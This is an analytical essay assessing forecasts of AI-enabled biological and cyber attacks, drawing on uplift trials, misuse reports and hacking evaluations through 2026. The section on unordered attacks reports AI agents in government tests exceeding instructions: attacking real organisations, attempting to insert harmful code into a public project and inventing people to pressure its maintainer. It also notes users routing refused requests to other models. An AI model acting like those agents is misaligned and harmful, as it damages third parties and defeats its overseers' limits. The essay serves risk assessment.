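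Neither experiment had a group that used only the internet. The MIT students could use search engines on their own devices, so nobody knows which discoveries came from the chatbots. Gopal and colleagues compared a model that had safeguards with one that did not, so their experiment measured the effect of the safeguards, not what AI adds to a search engine. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* made this objection in January 2024, arguing that earlier studies had shown that models could share dangerous information but not that they made it more accessible than existing resources did.

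Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection and said they were not claiming that chatbots offered otherwise unattainable information. They argued that chatbots affect what people do by saving them from searching many pages and helping them see quickly whether an idea is feasible. That is plausible, but testing whether people get further or faster with a chatbot than without one requires a comparison group.

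### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial assigns volunteers at random to work with or without AI, so that only luck and the AI can make the two groups differ. Both groups normally have the internet and the same amount of time. Researchers often express the result as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 2 means that AI doubled the success rate.

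The volunteers stand in for attackers, so the choice of volunteers determines which risk the trial tests. A trial with novices tests whether AI would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. Trained biologists already know much of what a chatbot could tell them, but they are also better at asking it questions and noticing its mistakes, so a result for one group is weak evidence about the other.

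Researchers must also decide what counts as success. The cheapest method is for experts to grade written plans or answers. But a plan can earn a high grade and still fail because of one wrong step, and someone with a perfect plan may lack the materials, equipment or manual skill to carry it out. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put in writing. Laboratory trials test it by having volunteers carry out safe procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, but these trials take months and cost far more.

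Statistical power, the chance that a trial will detect a real effect, depends on how many people take part and how often they succeed. In the largest laboratory trial, 5 of the 76 people without AI completed the main tasks, which is odds of 5 to 71. If AI had doubled those odds, about nine or ten of the 77 people with AI would have succeeded, and luck alone can easily produce a gap that small. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A null result from such a trial is therefore poor evidence against a moderate effect, though it is good evidence against an enormous one.

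### The planning trials of 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, the think tank RAND published the first of these comparisons, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), in which teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes 15 three-person teams and four scenarios. Every team had internet access, and in each scenario one team also had an unnamed chatbot and another team had a second chatbot. According to DailyAI, no team produced a workable plan, and the plans of teams with chatbots were marginally less viable than those of teams without them.

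RAND concluded that existing language models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh quotes a stronger version, that language models "do not increase the risk", and suggests that this wording overstates the results because the teams only wrote plans. The small number of teams also limited what the study could measure. Only one team used each chatbot in each scenario, so a weak team could have made a useful chatbot look useless.

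OpenAI's trial, published the same month, had 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well. Participants wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25.

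Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made, which covered several measures on five tasks in two groups. This correction requires stronger evidence from each comparison, because at the usual standard about one in twenty will look significant by luck alone. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. Its summary, "at most a mild uplift", fairly describes the averages but is too firm for a trial that could detect only very large effects.

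The experts gained more from AI than the students did, but this may have been because of missing safeguards rather than expertise. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

OpenAI also found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips for making biological threats were easier to find online than it had expected. Since bioterrorism has been rare, OpenAI suggested that access to laboratories and expertise was the more likely bottleneck. The argument resembles the one about election deepfakes, which were easier to make than to get people to see. If OpenAI is right, improvements to written plans should make less difference than the 2023 warnings implied.

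Anthropic's own planning trials in 2025 had a different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon did notably better with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. It also describes earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants. When Anthropic discussed its results in March 2025, it said that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Whether the improvement counts as dangerous depends on how many mistakes remain and how quickly newer models remove them, and an average score does not measure either.

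### From the screen to the laboratory

Two trials of novices published in February 2026 appear to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a desk, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered the scores.

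Hong and colleagues ran Active Site's laboratory trial. Only nine of the 153 novices completed the three core tasks, and AI made no detectable difference. The volunteers worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with training only in safety and the use of chatbots. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders.

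Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Since so few people finished, they also looked at partial progress, where the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with no benefit or with a doubling, but not easily with the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found on desk-based tasks. An earlier pilot trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared novices with and without AI at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but was far too small to settle the question.

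During the trial, volunteers without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Volunteers who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, the only task on which Hong and colleagues could test this properly.

In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site wrote that the results had surprised many experts and gave "some confidence there was not a large effect". One explanation was tacit knowledge, since chatbots can describe a technique but novices still have to learn to do it with their hands. The trial gives this explanation only mixed support. Growing cells takes sterile technique and a practised eye, yet more than half of the volunteers without AI managed it, far more than the researchers had expected.

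Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). With colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, they reread the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on a choice of materials that volunteers could make at a computer, with no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because the right materials were among those they had requested. According to the notebooks, only 29 of them went on to use the right materials with the right method. Twelve people completed that task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29.

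The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main barrier, but it does not show that better advice would have produced uplift. The 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful workers, in which case the others would have done worse than them in the lab even with perfect advice. The internet group would also need the same recount before the two groups could be compared.

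Later in 2026, trials tested stronger models and used different comparisons. Anthropic reported a planning trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model with 33 biologists with doctorates. They earned 64% of the available marks with the model and 37% with only the internet, a statistically significant gap, though no plan was fully viable. In November, the AI company Reflection described a small planning trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The trial compared Reflection's Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing rival, and had no internet-only group. Reflection acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody had tested the plans in a laboratory.

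A developer deciding whether to release a new model can reasonably compare it with an existing one, since an attacker could use the existing one anyway. But if every developer does this, the baseline keeps rising. If ten successive models each raised success by 20% over the last, together they would raise it about sixfold, and each developer could correctly report that its own model had added little. Measuring the total increase still requires control groups that use only the internet.

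### "Not yet" and "cannot rule out"

After RAND's null result, Mouton said that current models' failure to close the knowledge gap did not mean future models would also fail. That is true, and later models did improve, but someone could say the same whether or not the danger was approaching. RAND had been cautious from the start. In a preliminary report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) had written only that AI could produce concerning text and that its practical effect was a question for future research. RAND did update its position when it moved from that open question to "no measurable change so far", but Mouton's caveat about future models would have been more useful if he had described a result that would show the danger had arrived.

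In 2025 two other RAND researchers, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, argued that contemporary models did increase the risk. They thought that safety tests had overestimated tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their evidence was that leading models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, a finding that the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also cites. Brent and McKelvey were not authors of the earlier RAND study and used different evidence, though people sometimes describe their argument as RAND changing its mind. Accurate instructions show that a model has a dangerous capability, but not how much better a person would do with them than with published papers, which Mouton and colleagues had tried to measure.

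SecureBio's staff have continued the argument about tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. SecureBio has long held a position on this question, since its researchers also co-wrote both of the 2023 papers. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless does well on most of the tests of a genuine revision. They identify a cause for the null result, rely on records that others could check, and imply that repeating the trial with 2026 models should find more uplift. But they say only that it "could", so another null result would not quite refute them.

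In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 crossed this capability threshold. In July OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, treating it as highly capable in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

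When a company says it "cannot rule out" that a model is over the threshold, that is new evidence of danger only if a harmless model would be more likely to pass the same tests than a dangerous one. Suppose the company initially gives the model a 10% chance of being over the threshold. If its tests never clear a dangerous model and clear a harmless one half the time, failing to clear this model should raise the estimate to 18%, a modest increase. If the tests can't clear any capable model, dangerous or not, the estimate should stay at 10%, because the company has changed the burden of proof without learning anything new about the model.

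Anthropic's decision seems to have involved both the burden of proof and new evidence. Its policy already required it to show that a model was below the threshold. In 2025 the evidence changed, partly because of the planning trials, and a model failed a test that earlier models had passed. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's estimate of the risk changed, because the company gave no probability before or after. Readers who took the announcement as a prediction that Claude could help make a bioweapon misread it, because it expressed doubt about whether Claude could.

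The companies answer that the two possible errors differ greatly in the harm they would cause. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that when testing for danger, missing a real danger may be far more harmful than raising a false alarm, and that ordinary statistical methods mostly guard against false alarms. Anthropic added that switching the safeguards on early would let it improve them before they were strictly necessary. These are good reasons for a precaution, but they don't make the danger any more likely or establish what evidence would justify switching the safeguards off.

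The laboratory trial, the first good opportunity to ask this question, began about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Claude Opus 4 was among the models available to the volunteers, with its filters off. The trial's result for novices in a laboratory was much less alarming than the results of Anthropic's planning trials. But the volunteers could choose among several companies' models, and the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The leading models had also improved by the time Hong and colleagues published. A company could therefore reasonably keep its safeguards, but it should also say which future result would persuade it to relax them, because otherwise its claim that it cannot rule out the danger is as hard to refute as a claim that the danger has not arrived yet.

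### What is known about real attempts

By December 2026, no biological attack carried out with AI's help was publicly known. The best public evidence about attempts comes from five cases that Anthropic published in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Gounder (2026) describes each case in *Anthropic report*. Two involved funding applications for research on altering viruses, one of them by members of a group tied to a military research institute. In the third, a scientist spent weeks working on making bird flu spread more easily between people. The other two concerned toxins.

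All five could have been legitimate research, since scientists also study dangerous viruses and toxins to make vaccines and medicines. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from the cases whether the work was connected to a state weapons programme. Some of the researchers had hidden their location to use Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, which might suggest secrecy, or only that they wanted the best available tool. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases were "evidence not of the imminence of biological threats" but of research linked to worrying states.

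The people in these cases were trained scientists, some with state funding, whereas the warnings of 2023 described amateurs made newly capable by AI. Such amateurs may be missing from the cases because they are rare, because they use models that nobody monitors, or because the filters block them. The cases also don't show how much the strongest models would help, since none involved Anthropic's newer Fable or Mythos models, according to the broadcaster WDBO.

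One case also shows the limits of a single company's safeguards. One group was using a platform that automatically sent any request Claude refused to another company's model, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered. Amodei had warned in 2023 that even if responsible developers reduced the danger, others might not.

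The absence of an attack since 2023 adds very little to this evidence. If the world could expect one serious attempt every ten years without AI, and AI doubled that rate, the chance of three years without an attempt would fall from 74% to 55%. The lack of attacks therefore gives little support to sceptics of the danger, or to companies that credit their filters with preventing attacks.

Expert opinion has not settled the question either. Bettelheim and Owens report a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security specialists, in which 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Amodei had given the same horizon three years earlier. This does not prove that the date keeps slipping, because the forecasts come from different people and the survey question combined present and future risk. Asking about the two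 separately would have been much more informative.

### Scoring the two-to-three-year claim

Amodei's window ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and his claim was mainly about capability. The claim has held up well on knowledge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in the first half of 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) described in December how GPT-5 made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. The models had been unreliable assistants in 2023, but within three years they were better than most specialists at many written tasks.

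Amodei also said that AI might fill in "all the missing pieces", and nobody has publicly shown that it can. At the start of the window, models still gave novices wrong advice at an essential step of a simplified, harmless procedure. Models released before the window closed seem to have stopped making some of those mistakes, but a published laboratory trial would have to confirm that this makes a difference. Reflection says it is in the early stages of such trials. Amodei's claim about capability is best judged as mostly right about direction and speed, but unproven on "all". He spoke only of a "substantial risk", so he would not have been refuted even if the capability had not appeared at all.

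Amodei's warning was about what would happen without guardrails. Companies did add safeguards, so the public versions of their models can't be used to test it. But Hong and colleagues switched the filters off, which is very close to the situation he described. Trials like theirs can test a conditional warning even when everyone has heeded it.

Amodei predicted that AI could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large attack, not that any of them would try. Public evidence does not yet show that AI has widened this range. The people in the known cases already had training and institutional support, and the laboratory trial found that AI gave novices at most a modest benefit.

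He made no forecast about harm that could be proven wrong. Blumenthal's version put some of the most severe biological dangers two years away. That was wrong if it meant an attack by July 2025, but it may have been right if it meant only that the risk of an attack would be higher by then. The lack of an attack doesn't show whether the risk rose.

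## Incident reports and tests of AI hacking: warnings that were early

Biological attacks are very rare, but criminals and spies break into computers every day, so anyone checking a warning about AI hacking has plenty of attacks to examine. It is hard to tell which of them involved AI and whether they would have happened without it. Testing what the models can do is much easier, and in 2026 the test results exceeded several official forecasts.

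### What the 2018 report expected

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covers how people might misuse AI that existed then or could plausibly exist within five years. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei; Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who later worked on the release of GPT-2; and Rebecca Crootof, who made her deepfake bet four months after the paper came out.

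Their main argument about hacking was economic. A fraudster could send a million identical emails and hope a few people fell for them, or spend days researching one executive and writing a message that looked genuine. If AI did the research and the writing, criminals could tailor every message and still send a million. They also expected AI to speed up the search for vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker can use, and to let fraudsters imitate voices. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, a gang uses AI to keep improving its ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay, and tens of millions of victims have to pay 300 euros each.

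Brundage and colleagues wrote that the scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might not be technically possible in five years. They also expected attacks to grow only if people failed to build adequate defences. Most of the report is therefore a precautionary warning, but they did predict that attackers would probably start using machine learning soon if they hadn't already. They cited a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected AI-assisted attacks within 12 months. At the time, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case of such an attack.

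The five years ended in February 2023. In December 2022, *The security threat of AI enabled cyberattacks*, a study for Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, found "little evidence of AI-enabled attacks in the wild". The exception was voice fraud. In July 2019 criminals imitated the voice of an energy company's chief executive and obtained $243,000, and a similar fraud in 2020 sought $35 million. The Black Hat respondents' 12 months had ended by early 2019 at the latest, so on the public record the majority were wrong, though only by months if voice fraud counts as an attack.

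The 2018 report was right that voice imitation would be useful to criminals within five years, but automated hacking took longer. In November 2025, two years and nine months after the five years ended, an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion. Brundage and colleagues could say that they were wrong only about the timing, a defence that Tetlock often heard from experts. The defence is better here than usual because the benefits to attackers that the report described did appear. Still, a defender who spent heavily in 2018 to stop AI hackers would mostly have been preparing for attacks that came seven years later.

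Some early use of AI may also have gone undetected in 2022. Traficom thought it very likely that states were already using AI to research their targets. It explained that investigators rarely see the computers attackers work from, and that AI mostly improved existing methods without leaving distinctive traces. Detection improved once attackers began to use commercial chatbots, because the companies running the chatbots could see the attackers' requests, but the companies' records can't show what states were doing in 2022.

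### How the official assessments changed

After a 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, governments commissioned a regular review of the evidence. It has described AI hacking differently each time. In May 2024 the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking in a way that would favour attackers over defenders. Eight months later the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that attackers were "beginning to use" AI and that the risks were growing but limited. State-sponsored groups had reportedly used it for modest tasks such as translating technical papers and fixing errors in scripts.

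By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues had "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers were using AI. In one leading competition, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish without human help, and Bengio and colleagues thought models still could not reliably complete long, multi-stage attacks.

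This is a good example of a group updating its views. Each edition said what evidence was missing, and the next changed its conclusion when some of that evidence arrived. But this was a slow way to keep up with the technology, and the 2026 edition's doubt about long attacks was out of date within two months, at least for simulated ones.

Bengio and colleagues also looked for data on whether AI had made attacks more common or more damaging. Many figures were rising. One company counted 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations than the year before, and another found that ten major ransomware groups were stealing nearly twice as much data. But Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had played a limited part in the growth of data theft, probably secondary to other causes. They were more confident that AI had contributed to phishing, because several sources had seen criminals use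 it for that. They also noted that recorded attacks may rise only because defenders have become better at detecting them.

### The second famous withholding

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws.

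It gave three examples of flaws that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had remained for 16 years in widely used video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a group of flaws in Linux that together could let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

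Outsiders could not check most of the rest. Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so publishing them would have helped attackers. It published hashes of the details instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and even a small change to the document produces a different code. When Anthropic publishes a flaw, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company had the same description in April. This prevents Anthropic from backdating later discoveries, but it doesn't prove that the flaws were serious.

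After finding a flaw in software, an attacker must still build an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to do something the software should prevent. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the ability to build exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview. In internal tests, the model had built exploits and combined them into complete attacks.

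Anthropic gave the model to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and seven other launch partners, and to more than 40 organisations that maintain important software. The partners and organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay, so the programme was also a way to win customers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) immediately accepted the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

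Anthropic said in the announcement that it would "not be long" before similar capabilities spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It did not give a probability for either claim. The first soon began to look right, since OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks, but OpenAI was not the kind of developer Anthropic was worried about.

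Anthropic soon widened access. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor, to selected users, and Claude Fable 5 to everyone. The wiki mythos.one describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model, except that it passes dangerous requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. In October Anthropic widened access again, with three levels for security professionals. These steps roughly match what Anthropic said in April, that a general release would depend on better safeguards.

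### What the British tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently within days. The model's 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles got the most attention. But these puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to take many steps in the right order over hours or weeks.

AISI had built a simulated company network to test this. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second network that imitated an industrial control system.

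The simulated company was an easy target. It had no active defenders and lacked some common security tools, the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the attack began with the model inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access, and that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The result supports Anthropic's claim of a large advance, but doesn't establish that the model could get into any particular bank.

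The number of attempts was also small. With 3 successes in 10, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, and Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it also succeeded 3 times in 10. The two models could get the same result even if one's true success rate were several times the other's. Yellow also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial network in 3 of 10.

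AISI's own forecasts underestimated progress, the opposite error from warning too early. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the earlier projections.

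### The argument in May

Six weeks after the announcement, many security professionals thought governments had overreacted. *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Reuters article in Insurance Journal, quotes Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep. Evans called the model "a real technical advance", but said nobody had the evidence to justify such a strong response. An unnamed researcher with early access said AI had been finding more flaws than people could deal with "for months if not years", and thought the difficult work was checking the flaws and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, said most threats still didn't involve AI and criminals were already very good without it.

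Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had made one of the more alarming videos about Mythos. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he gave a 50% chance that people had overstated its cyber capabilities. He did not think the absence of visible disasters was strong evidence either way. Safeguards might be working, most break-ins might still be secret, criminals might be slow to change their habits, or Mythos might be so far ahead of other models that attackers had nothing like it.

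Wiblin was right about the first weeks, when the absence of a public disaster was weak evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. Only around 50 vetted organisations had access to the model, so a disaster was unlikely even if Anthropic had described it accurately. If someone was 50% confident in Anthropic's account, and the chance of a disaster was 3% if the account was accurate and 1% if it was exaggerated, the absence of one would lower their confidence to 49.5%.

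But the practitioners also said that similar tools had been available for a long time, which makes the absence of a disaster stronger evidence against the danger. Suppose that, with such tools in general use, the chance of a disaster each month is 15% if they are very dangerous and 3% if they are not. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the tools are very dangerous should then drop to 47% after one month without a disaster, and to 31% after six. Wiblin answered that if ordinary models could already do this, people should be more worried, because more attackers would have them. That is a good reason to fear what the tools can do, but it is less convincing as a forecast of damage, because those attackers had apparently already had the tools for months without causing a disaster.

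The claim that the tools were already available needs qualifying, because the unnamed researcher said that older models needed much more detailed instructions and that Mythos had "lowered" the barrier to entry. An expert could have had an excellent tool for a year while most criminals couldn't use it. If so, the quiet months before April would be weak evidence of what happens when a less skilled person gets the new model.

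The practitioners' best argument was that if attackers already have more ways into computers than they have time to use, a machine that finds new ones will not help them much. People who reasoned the same way correctly predicted that deepfakes would have little effect in 2024. The argument seems likely to hold for ransomware gangs that get in through stolen passwords. It is less reassuring about well-protected targets, where a shortage of usable flaws may be keeping attackers out. On 11 May Google had announced the first known case of a major criminal group using AI to find an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale, so at least one group thought new flaws were worth the effort.

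Wiblin's four explanations could excuse almost any quiet period, and he offered them after critics had pointed to this one. His correction was more impressive, because he identified both the wrong claim and the faulty step behind it, which many forecasters never do, and he did so within weeks. In April he had called Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", and he now wished he hadn't. He explained that iPhones are very hard to break into, that Anthropic had not shown that the model could get into fully updated Windows, Mac or Linux machines, and that finding a serious flaw in a system is not enough to break into it. He still believed that AI had become extremely important for computer security.

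### Epoch AI's review

In June the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group considered building exploits and finding flaws separately, and reached a different answer for each.

Epoch combined about 15 exploit tests into one scale and fitted a trend to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score. Several of the tests Epoch used came from the models' developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, but AISI's results were broadly consistent with Epoch's.

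Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 major organisations and found about 2.4 times the 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May. The new model may not account for the whole rise, because Project Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search for flaws, and OpenAI was paying for a similar programme. If the organisations searched three times as hard in May, and discoveries rose in proportion, the extra effort would have tripled the total, leaving the model to explain only a further rise of about 20%. Nobody has published a figure for the extra effort, so the model's actual contribution is unknown.

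Firefox offers a slightly better comparison because the data cover one product over time. Wiblin reports that the browser's security fixes rose from 25 in January to 423 in April. They had already reached about 65 a month in February and March, when Mozilla was using an older Claude model with new software to direct it. Wiblin concluded that the new software and Mythos had both made a large difference. Mozilla probably also spent more on the search in April, so this comparison has the same weakness as Epoch's, to a lesser degree.

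The least dramatic result came from curl, a program for transferring data that many other products use. Its developers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw "no evidence" that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch took this as a sign that older models were already very good at finding flaws. That seems right for curl, but a program with few serious flaws left is a poor test for comparing tools, since even a perfect tool would find almost nothing.

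Overall, Epoch judged that Mythos Preview was a big advance at building exploits and probably a smaller one at finding flaws, where its main advantage was raising fewer false alarms. The company's warning had some substance. Epoch expected that releasing such capabilities widely would force developers to fix flaws much faster or face many more successful attacks. This prediction is useful because Epoch said what should change, though not by how much or by when.

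Defenders found and reported most of the record numbers of vulnerabilities to get them fixed, so the totals don't count as harm. If developers fix the flaws before attackers exploit them, software may be safer after a record year. The danger lies between discovery and repair, which is why Anthropic's figure of 99% unfixed was more worrying than the thousands of flaws it found.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

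In the summer of 2026, AI models attacked real organisations without any criminal directing them. AISI discovered one such episode on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a system it was using for tests. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs a model had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the developer in charge, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

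It had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Some of its instructions had also misled a model into believing that it couldn't finish the exercise within the rules. One agent took most of the 19 actions during a single long effort, so 10 runs in 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere.

OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own. AISI thought these cases together suggested that the risk had changed, because harm could now come from capable agents exceeding their instructions during research as well as from people misusing public models. AISI did not yet know when the agent in its own tests had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed that everything was fictional. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra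 attacked shared software without authorisation more often in simulations than the company's earlier models did.

The July incident shows that a model may attack real targets without being told to, though its most serious attempts failed. The summer's accidents, including this one, are not evidence that the 2018 warnings about AI-assisted crime came true, because Brundage and colleagues considered only people who deliberately used AI to harm others and left accidents to a different field of research.

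In its response, AISI admitted a mistake. It had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved, even though it had spent months telling others how quickly they were advancing. It then restricted access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

### The position in December 2026

Models' hacking ability kept growing in the autumn. A model crosses the "Critical" hacking threshold in OpenAI's policy if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met this threshold. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source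 Maintainers in Testing* that Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach it.

Companies went from "cannot rule out" to "has reached" much faster for hacking than for biology, where they are still at "cannot rule out". Testers can safely let a model attack real software on their own computers, but nobody can let it help build a real virus. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top category, "Elite".

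Irregular also tested whether the models could carry out an attack from start to finish. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding adds that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits, and that it found unknown, exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself. The results on real software partly address one reservation about AISI's April tests, that the simulated company was an easy target, but they don't show whether Astra could get past people defending a network.

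In June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly called for action and warned that the danger was months away. This was a reasonable warning about what models could do, and the later tests of GPT-6 Astra support it. It can't yet be scored as a prediction of damage, because "months" has no definite end and it is unclear how much damage would count.

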